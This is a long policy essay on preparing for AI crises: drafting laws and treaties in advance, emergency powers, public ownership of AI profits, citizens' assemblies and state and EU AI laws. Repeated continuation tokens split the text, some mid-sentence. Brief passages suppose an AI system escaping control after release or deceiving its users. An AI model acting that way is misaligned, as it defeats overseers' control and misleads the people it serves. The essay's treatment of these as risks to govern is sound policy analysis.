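The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2009. Some developing countries resisted for years, partly because they expected the substitutes to be expensive. In November 2015, governments agreed to work towards an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, and they adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, 11 months later. Chatham House believes the existing draft made the final agreement faster.

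That is plausible, but the draft did not remove the objections, and about seven years passed between the first proposals and the agreement. Negotiators also changed the terms. Most developing countries got more time than rich ones, and India and several Gulf states got even more. No sudden disaster produced the agreement, so it doesn't show how a text drafted in advance would perform in an emergency. It is better evidence for the value of an existing treaty, because the Montreal Protocol already had regular meetings, a procedure for handling countries that broke the rules, and a fund to help poorer ones comply.

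Chatham House sets three conditions for a useful plan. Governments must settle its scope, main obligations and wording in advance. They must be able to adapt it to the crisis, preferably by choosing from separate parts. And they must have working institutions to carry it out. The third condition is difficult to meet because no AI treaty has institutions comparable to the Montreal Protocol's.

The first is difficult too, because countries disagree about those obligations. Chatham House proposes agreeing on a draft and leaving enforcement, costs and limits on national sovereignty until later. This would probably make a draft easier to agree on, but it would leave the most divisive questions to be settled during the crisis, as the nuclear accident guidelines written before Chernobyl did.

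Some of Chatham House's other recommendations don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to cover financial shocks involving AI. The UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents. National AI institutes could take on formal roles in a crisis, and allied countries could form joint teams of experts. Governments could also open emergency channels with companies and with rival states, and practise using them.

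Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave American campaigners similar advice after the November 2026 elections. He said they should draft excellent legislation before the next warning shot, while they have time to think. He suggested that willingness to act might soon be 10 or 100 times greater. That is a guess, and research on natural disasters casts doubt on whether a worse shock reliably brings better policy. But the effort of drafting early is small compared with the harm a law written in a few days could do.

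Wiblin also warned that the politics would be different after a severe incident. Campaigners have tried to interfere with AI companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference. Many of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would need a simple message for voters, which Wiblin expects to be "ban superintelligence". Drafters could prepare by defining superintelligence and deciding who would test for it. Otherwise, Congress might pass a popular ban that nobody could enforce.

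### Plans that others can see

A government's plan may depend on a company that has made different plans. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say too little about what happens if prevention fails. One company might expect a cloud provider to shut down a system, while the provider waits for a government order. Companies have little incentive to solve this alone, because they would be paying for preparation that benefits everyone.

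Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Sensitive plans could remain confidential, and a country could start its own registry without waiting for an international agreement.

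Good plans could earn a company access to government contracts or public computing power. A company might also have to put up a bond, money it would lose if it broke its promises. The bond would have to be large. If delaying a model as promised would cost a company $2 billion, and breaking the promise carried a 50% chance of losing the bond, the bond would need to exceed $4 billion to give the company a financial reason to comply.

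Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans. He also proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios, so that companies and officials could not easily shape them in their own favour. Nobody has tested the registry on AI, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

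Companies could do some of this without a registry or a new law. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that developers set up formal routes for reporting serious concerns to senior staff and write down why they believe a system is safe. Insurers, investors and large customers could reward companies that do so. These are early findings from a literature review, interviews and five exercises, and they don't show how a company would behave when safety conflicted with a large profit.

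### Delay and company influence

Preparation can also become an excuse to put off a decision. A minister could fund an AI institute, announce that the country is ready, and postpone binding rules every year. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't specify how a government would recognise that point. A reader of Bullock's article said that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

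As a safeguard, the law that created the capacity could require legislators to vote, perhaps every two years, on whether the evidence justified binding rules. Legislators could still reject such rules, but they would have to do so publicly.

The capacity may also deteriorate. Another reader said that a June 2026 US Supreme Court ruling let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and argued that such political control makes it very difficult to build an expert staff. If so, a country could spend heavily on readiness and lose much of that capacity after an election.

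Companies may also influence the plans, because drafters need information that companies hold. Winter and Bullock cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for more government testing as a sign that such testing is widely accepted. But drafters who include only measures that put almost no burden on companies will tend to leave out the ones companies most oppose.

California's SB 1047 shows how a flexible rule can become rigid during drafting. Earlier versions let a regulator update the definition of the models covered. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups and others that the bill would affect only very large businesses, but it also made the bill more likely to become outdated. Publishing drafts early, with the names of those who proposed changes, would let others object before an emergency. Audits and whistleblower protections would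 make officials less dependent on what companies choose to tell them.

### Emergency powers

Winter and Bullock deliberately exclude a large expansion of emergency powers from their proposal. Such powers appeal to people who fear a loss of control or an AI-assisted biological attack, because a government might have to act very quickly. But they could also help leaders punish opponents or stay in office.

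They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to abuse powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to exclude a company from defence supply chains or make it change a model. Omitting emergency powers could therefore leave a government unable to stop a problem it fully understood.

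Chatham House proposes granting officials some powers before a crisis. They could demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a company operates and call on international partners. Courts and outside scrutiny would limit these powers, and the government would have to be open about how it used them. These safeguards would address misuse during the crisis, but Chatham House does not say when the powers should end.

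An expiry date on a power helps only if someone other than the person using it controls the renewal. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. Secrecy can also weaken expiry dates, as it did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

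In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. A simple majority of the legislature could extend them for a few months, but further extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. This would let a minority end powers that most members had come to accept as normal. The powers could also lapse while the danger continued, so a government facing a long AI emergency would need to pass an ordinary law before they lapsed.

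As another safeguard, Winter and Bullock suggest that legislatures could forbid officials to use any AI system that fails a test of whether it would refuse an illegal order. Soldiers and civil servants can sometimes stop an abuse by refusing to take part, but an official with an obedient AI system might not need their help. The test would be hardest to design for an emergency, when courts may not yet have decided which orders are legal.

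## Can the public deliberate about AI as a public good before the choices are made?

Even with a plan drafted before a crisis, a society must still decide who pays for safety, who receives the money made from AI and how much danger is worth accepting. Supporters of public deliberation want ordinary citizens to discuss these choices before companies and ministers make them. They often call AI a "public good", a term with a narrower meaning in economics than in politics.

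### Which parts of AI are public goods

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is a common example. Some parts of AI fit this definition, but several that people call public do not.

| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Is it easy to exclude people? | Public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
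| Published safety research | No | No | Yes |
| Protection from an AI catastrophe | No | No | Yes |
| Data | No | Yes, unless the holder publishes it | Only once published |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| A share in the profits | Yes | Yes | No |

Any number of companies can train models on the same medical records, but whoever holds the records can refuse access or charge for it. A chip running one company's job cannot run another's at the same time, and a dollar paid to one citizen cannot also be paid to another.

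A model that anyone can download also meets the economic definition of a public good, although running it takes computing power. Economists apply the term to things that are hard to withhold, whether or not they benefit the public. If criminals use such a model, the damage may fall on people who never wanted it.

Politicians usually mean something else by "public good." Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, calls AI a "public resource" because companies built it on the knowledge and creative work of millions of people. This is a moral claim about who should own AI, and it could be right even though shares in a company are not a public good in the economic sense.

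### Why countries spend too little on safety

Suppose a safety research programme costs 10 and each of ten countries would gain 3 from it. A country that paid for it alone would lose 7, so none would, even though the ten together would gain 30. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 1 and be better off by 2. But each would do better still if the other nine paid, since it could read the published results for free.

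A smaller group could also pay for the research.

| Countries sharing the cost | Each pays | Each gains overall | If one country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | The research was not worth starting |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | The other three stop, and the country that left gets nothing |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | The other four continue, and the country that left gains 3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | The other nine continue, and the country that left gains 3 |

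A group of four countries has reason to stay together, because the research ends if any of them leaves. Larger groups tend to shrink towards four, and every country would prefer to be one of the six that pay nothing. Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce some safety research, but the countries may spend years waiting for one another to begin. A country that expected to gain more than 10 by itself would pay without waiting.

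Protection from catastrophe can be harder to provide. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend on the "weakest link", as when one gap in a sea wall floods a whole island. If nine countries test their AI systems carefully and the tenth releases one that escapes control, all ten may suffer.

Within a country, taxation solves the problem of people leaving others to pay, but it also means that the state decides for everybody how much to spend and how much danger remains. Nobody can buy a lower personal risk of an AI catastrophe the way they can buy a safer car. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it people should accept in return for earlier medical advances. Sharing the profits is a different kind of problem, because money is easy to divide and giving one person more leaves less for others, but it has no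 technical answer either.

### Public computing

Governments provide some things that are not public goods, such as libraries and railways. One argument for public computing is that university researchers produce public goods such as safety research but cannot afford the chips that large companies buy.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that makes frontier developers publish their safety policies, also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The group has to report by January 2027, and the legislature has yet to fund the cluster. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand its public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre went further and built a language model, Apertus, released in September 2025 for anyone to use.

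These projects leave open who should get computing time first. An hour of computing given to a start-up is not available to someone testing whether a model deceives its users. Officials can set the priorities quietly through application forms, or a legislature can set them in public.

### Sharing the profits

Sen. Bernie Sanders made the boldest proposal for sharing AI profits in June 2026. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the tax would apply to firms with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress.

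Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. That is a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money when he introduced the bill, and companies without profits rarely pay dividends. If the fund had to sell 5% of its shares each year to make the payments, it would gradually give up the control that Sanders also wants. A 50% stake would fall to 25% in under 14 years, however fast the companies grew.

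In April 2026, OpenAI made a more modest proposal: a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning: if machines do more of the work, income will go mainly to the people who own them, so more people need to be owners. In July, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* reported that the company might contribute up to 5% of its own shares. A fund that held 5% of a $1 trillion company and paid out at Sanders's rate would give each American about $7 a year. Many companies would have to join before the payments made much difference to anyone.

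Public ownership also affects safety. Senator Angus King of Maine told Semafor that it would create a "built-in conflict of interest", because a government might hesitate to pass a rule that reduced the value of its own shares (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). If a six-month delay for safety tests reduced the companies' value by $100 billion, a fund with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion and one with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. Sanders replies in effect that the larger stake lets the public order the delay. But the commissioners would decide whether to order it, and they would know that every American was expecting a payment.

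Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns at most 10% of any one company, so it is a good precedent for sharing wealth but not for controlling an industry. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent danger from AI but rejects public shareholdings as the remedy. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI firms to support workers who lose their jobs, which would raise money without making the government a shareholder.

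None of these plans gives citizens a direct part in the decision. OpenAI invited people to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process". Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) mentions more than 400 emailed responses, all from people who chose to write in. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press (*OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*) called the document marketing presented as policy.

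By about the start of December 2026, the American government had acquired stakes in 41 companies, mostly outside AI, and President Trump was reportedly considering one in the chipmaker Nvidia. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that Congress had not approved the strategy (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher, has argued for "pre-distribution", which means settling who owns what before AI creates the wealth instead of redistributing it afterwards (The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*). Agreement may be easier to reach while nobody knows which companies will win, but government stakes like these leave less time to reach it.

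### How a deliberative process works

A deliberative process is meant to find out what people would want if they had time to learn about a question and discuss it. It usually has five parts, and the Citizens' Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, which met in November 2025, shows how they work. The AI centre at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

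EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly whose organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the people they contacted, 734 answered a survey, 177 of those were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part. Volunteers were more likely than survey respondents overall to have a university-level education (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7% compared with 11%).

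The organisers used a weighted draw to correct for differences between the volunteers and the population. For example, if graduates make up 40% of the population but 50% of volunteers, each graduate gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and everyone else a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. In the final group, 38% had a university-level education and 8% placed themselves on the political right. Weighting cannot correct for the traits that make someone willing to spend two weekends talking about AI.

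**Balanced evidence.** Participants hear from experts and question them, so the choice of speakers matters a great deal. Learning more about AI does not push everyone in the same direction. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view of AI after their four days. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people who attended a Harvard lecture event on the risk that AI could destroy humanity left more worried, and their average estimate of that risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the Harvard audience chose to attend and did not deliberate.

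**Facilitated discussion.** Trained facilitators keep confident speakers from dominating. The Swiss participants agreed on their own rules for listening and speaking time, then worked in small groups and brought the results back to the full assembly.

**Opinion before and after.** A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, puts the same questions to participants at the beginning and end. News may change people's minds in the meantime, so careful organisers also question a control group that does not deliberate. They then calculate

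effect = change among participants − change in the control group.

If support for a licensing law rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, deliberation accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points gained among participants.

Someone with the power to make decisions has to receive the result of a public deliberation and do something with it. Many deliberative exercises on AI have lacked this.

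*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises research on earlier deliberative polls, which found that average opinions often changed substantially and that participants learned a good deal. It also reports that deliberation can bring political opponents closer together on complicated policy questions, though not on symbolic ones tied to identity. This is moderately encouraging for AI, because most questions about testing or liability have not yet become matters of party loyalty.

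### What recent exercises produced

The 40 Swiss participants chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, long-term public funding for AI research, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In their statement, they asked politicians to act without delay and to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

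None of the proposals dealt directly with losing control of AI, although 63% of people in the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that it could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's call for stronger national and international research on AI's technical, social and ethical aspects came closest to a public good in the economist's sense. Most of its other proposals concerned harms people can already see, such as scams and copied artwork. A short assembly with an open agenda may have the same difficulty as voters, who notice relief more easily than prevention.

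In the exit survey, 39 people reported how their views had changed. There was no control group, so the survey is weaker evidence than a deliberative poll. The organisers published the proposals as a "working basis" for later debate. No ministry or parliament had promised to answer them.

Also in November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, took part in the project. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asked users about their cultural norms to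 one that guessed from their location or language.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these preferences but does not name any product that Meta changed because of them. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, another of the companies, said the findings underscored the importance of "our key focus areas". Cohere may have listened carefully, but its saying that the findings confirmed its existing priorities is no evidence that the public influenced it. The companies have at least continued to take part, and Stanford planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

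A month earlier, the same Stanford lab had held a deliberative poll on a 2024 Colorado act about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes discussions among 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The design was stronger than the Swiss one, and the participants had an actual law to discuss. But with 52 people, a 50% result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it is hard to say what Coloradans would conclude.

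The changes to the Colorado act came instead from a policy working group whose members included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce. The group agreed on a new version in March 2026, and The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* attributes the agreement to hard discussions within the group. Its members may have read the poll, but they had to satisfy the organisations represented in the group, and the citizens who had deliberated were not part of it.

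The European Commission has done more than Colorado to give a panel someone to report to. In November 2026, about 150 people chosen by lot from all 27 EU countries finished three sessions on democratic resilience, which covered AI among many other topics. They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which leaves it free to use all or none of them.

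### Earlier exercises

The clearest case of citizens changing an AI company's practice involved a small change. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's own, and somewhat less biased. It did not adopt the full public set for its products, but it later added one of those principles, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude models.

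In the same year, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported that participants' opinions changed significantly, and that the views of people with and without experience of chatbots moved closer together.

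Taiwan is the best example of public deliberation leading to law. In March 2024, about 450 people took part in an online assembly on AI and false information, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has credited the assembly with helping to build agreement. However, fake celebrity advertisements had already cheated many Taiwanese people, so the assembly was responding to a familiar harm rather than preparing for a new one.

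Belgium's panel of 60 citizens shows how bad timing can waste public deliberation. The panel met from February to April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, to discuss how Europe should approach AI. But negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023.

### Who sets the question

Sponsors can influence the result of a deliberative exercise before it begins. Stanford presented its forum on AI agents as a chance to weigh in on "tech policy and product development decisions" with difficult trade-offs (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). The sponsoring companies did not ask whether they should build such agents or who should own the profits. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticizes deliberative polls more generally, because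 participants can choose only among options fixed in advance and framing the questions differently might have produced a different "public opinion".

Organisers have several ways to limit this. Stanford asked outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, to check its briefing papers for balance. The Swiss organisers let participants pick their own issues. In Taiwan, the civic project vTaiwan collected statements about AI online, used an algorithm to find the most divisive, and brought participants together to discuss the top five.

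The vTaiwan results suggest that such participants do not simply absorb what organisers tell them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) found that only 30% changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. It also measured polarisation as

spread of opinions after deliberation ÷ spread before,

where the spread is the standard deviation. A result below 1 means that people moved closer together. This catches something that an average can miss, since the average stays the same if equal numbers of people move in opposite directions.

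An open agenda does not remove a sponsor's influence either. EPFL paid for part of the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors was the head speaker on both days of expert evidence. The participants then recommended lasting funds for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities had been the most trusted institutions in the survey beforehand, so they may well have made the same recommendation without EPFL's involvement. But it would be easier to rule out EPFL's influence if the organiser had had no stake in the answer.

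### What happens to the recommendations

Governments sometimes ignore citizens' assemblies. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter". He later rejected some, and his government weakened many others. The convention's 150 members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

France may not be typical. In a 2020 review of deliberative exercises, the OECD found that public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55 cases with data on implementation, and none in 11%. The review had collected nearly 300 cases, so the 55 may over-represent authorities that followed the recommendations. Many of the cases also concerned local planning, where a council could act alone and faced no opposition from a powerful industry.

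Ireland's assembly on abortion had a better route to political action. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason in early pregnancy, a position many politicians thought voters would never accept. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Campaigners had worked on the issue for decades, so the assembly could not have caused all of that support. But it showed cautious politicians that a mixed group of citizens could discuss abortion and reach a clear view.

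Irish politicians now want to do the same for AI. A citizens' jury of 24 people spent the last four months of 2024 considering AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025)). The Irish parliament's AI committee then asked for a national citizens' assembly in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in its second (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The committee had to ask twice, which suggests that a government can easily put off even the decision to consult.

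A legislature could bind itself to respond to citizens' recommendations. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had to debate the recommendations of its permanent citizens' council system and explain why it rejects any of them. This requirement makes it more embarrassing for parliament to ignore citizens.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more forceful approach. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, would study AI for three months and then choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. Companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit proposed constitutions. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three chosen by the council.

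Frazier's council would have real influence without a ban, since a company that refused would lose only its government business. The council would depend on officials and industry experts for its training materials, and on a federal agency to judge which constitutions were safe. If all the good candidates came from the largest companies, the council would be choosing among the industry's preferences. The public could submit alternatives, but writing one that works in training takes skills and computing power that few people outside those companies have.

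### Systems that do not exist yet

People find it hard to form considered opinions about AI systems that don't exist yet. Participants may imagine today's chatbots with a few improvements, or something from a film. Organisers can describe a future system, but their description is itself a forecast, and a group that hears only one forecast will deliberate about that future alone.

Experts also struggle to predict AI, as their forecasting record shows, so a government that waited for reliable foresight would consult nobody. Citizens can say what should happen if AI gains certain abilities without predicting whether it will. Participants in Stanford's forum did this when they accepted riskier uses of AI agents on condition that the user kept the final say. The Cambridge review board likewise set conditions for recombinant DNA research while the danger was still hypothetical.

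A citizens' assembly could give conditional answers to questions about sharing and limits. It could consider what should happen to AI profits if they exceeded, say, a tenth of national income, or how strong the evidence of danger should be before an official may delay a model. Its conclusions could help set a trigger for action, with citizens choosing the purpose and specialists choosing the measurement. Nobody has yet shown that people would stand by such answers once the profits or the danger became real. Anthropic's and Stanford's exercises do not settle this, because they covered products that participants could already try or easily picture.

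A council that met every two years, as Frazier suggests, could revise its advice as it learned more. Public deliberation can also be faster than legislation. The Swiss assembly went from its first meeting to agreed proposals in 16 days, and the EU's panel took three months, whereas a major law can take three years. Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology and democracy, argued in a 2023 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that spending on better democratic processes should reach a tenth of spending on AI progress. He put the chance of a dystopian future at over 95% without a great effort and as low as 10% with one. Those probabilities are guesses, but his point that AI budgets far exceed the money available for public consultation is easy to accept.

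### From forty people to everyone else

Even a successful assembly prepares only its participants unless its conclusions reach the rest of the public. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that journalists and campaigners can spread the participants' reasons, and that other people may find those reasons persuasive because the group resembles them. Ireland's referendum is consistent with this. There is little evidence either way for AI, since few people outside the deliberations on AI have heard of them.

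Another approach is to include many more people. The Collective Intelligence Project ran six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. People in different countries shared a concern about fairness and wanted explanations when AI made decisions about them. The organisation says a later round with 1,103 people was not nationally representative. Online dialogues of this size also give each person much less time with experts and one another than a four-day assembly does.

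When a public good crosses borders, numbers matter less than authority. Swiss or Irish citizens can decide what their own country should contribute to safety research, but they cannot commit the other nine countries in the example. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises a report by Connected by Data, a British campaign group, that sets out five ways to hold a worldwide deliberation. They range from creating an independent global assembly to adding AI to the agenda of assemblies that will meet anyway. The last option is the cheapest and may be the most likely to happen, because a global assembly would itself be a public good, and each government would prefer another to pay for it.

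## What have legislatures done about advanced AI before any disaster?

Some legislatures passed laws on advanced AI before July 2026, when a series of AI incidents began to draw wide public attention. Lawmakers wrote these laws while the worst harms were still hypothetical, so the laws are a fairly direct test of whether democracies can prepare without a disaster. The EU passed the broadest law, and three American states passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Britain and the US federal government relied mainly on institutes that test models with the companies' consent.

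### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and left unclear who would be responsible for a model with thousands of uses. Member states were already discussing this gap when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the product's success made the gap much harder to ignore. Negotiators added duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

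ChatGPT got politicians' attention without causing a disaster, because it was popular and surprisingly capable. This suggests that a new product, like a disaster, can open a policy window, at least when a bill is already under negotiation.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since August 2025, providers have had to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that threshold or classify a model below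 it as posing systemic risk.

The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### The duties that the EU postponed

The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for sensitive decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending or border control, and AI that helps keep a regulated product such as a medical device safe. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to:

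- look for foreseeable risks and reduce them for as long as the product is in use;
- check that the training data are representative, and test for bias;
- keep technical records and automatic logs;
- explain the system's limits to employers;
- design the system so that a person can supervise and overrule it;
- show that it is accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

The company would then have to confirm that the system met these requirements and register it before selling it. The rules for sensitive decisions were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later.

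Pressure to delay the EU AI Act grew in the summer of 2025. Poland suggested a pause in June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. A trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple also lobbied for a looser approach. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year halt to the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Euronews, 2025). Until then, most of the lobbying had come from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

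The Commission's spokesman replied that "there is no pause". Less than five months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk duties. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026)), six days before the first of those duties would have started. It postponed the rules for sensitive decisions to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028.

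The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for delaying AI rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. These are reasonable grounds for some delay, since companies can't easily meet unwritten standards. But they also mean the EU had passed rules without building the capacity to apply them.

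The Commission had proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards were available, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but give nobody a reason to finish the standards early.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company that starts selling hiring software in 2027 could avoid rules that would have applied to it under the old timetable.

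The same law added a ban on AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban was due to apply from December 2026, and the preamble describes an "urgent need" created by the spread of "nudification" apps. European lawmakers therefore acted quickly against a visible harm while postponing duties meant to prevent mostly unseen ones.

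### California and New York

California's SB 1047 of 2024 was the most demanding of the American bills. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

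OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of what people used them for, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report.

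SB 53 mainly requires frontier developers to be open about what they do. Large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and it limits fines to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

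New York lawmakers dropped similar provisions from the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also initially passed an audit requirement that is not in the final law.

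### Illinois brings back audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had sponsors from both parties.

| Bill | Whom it covers | What it requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown method, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Never, because of the veto |
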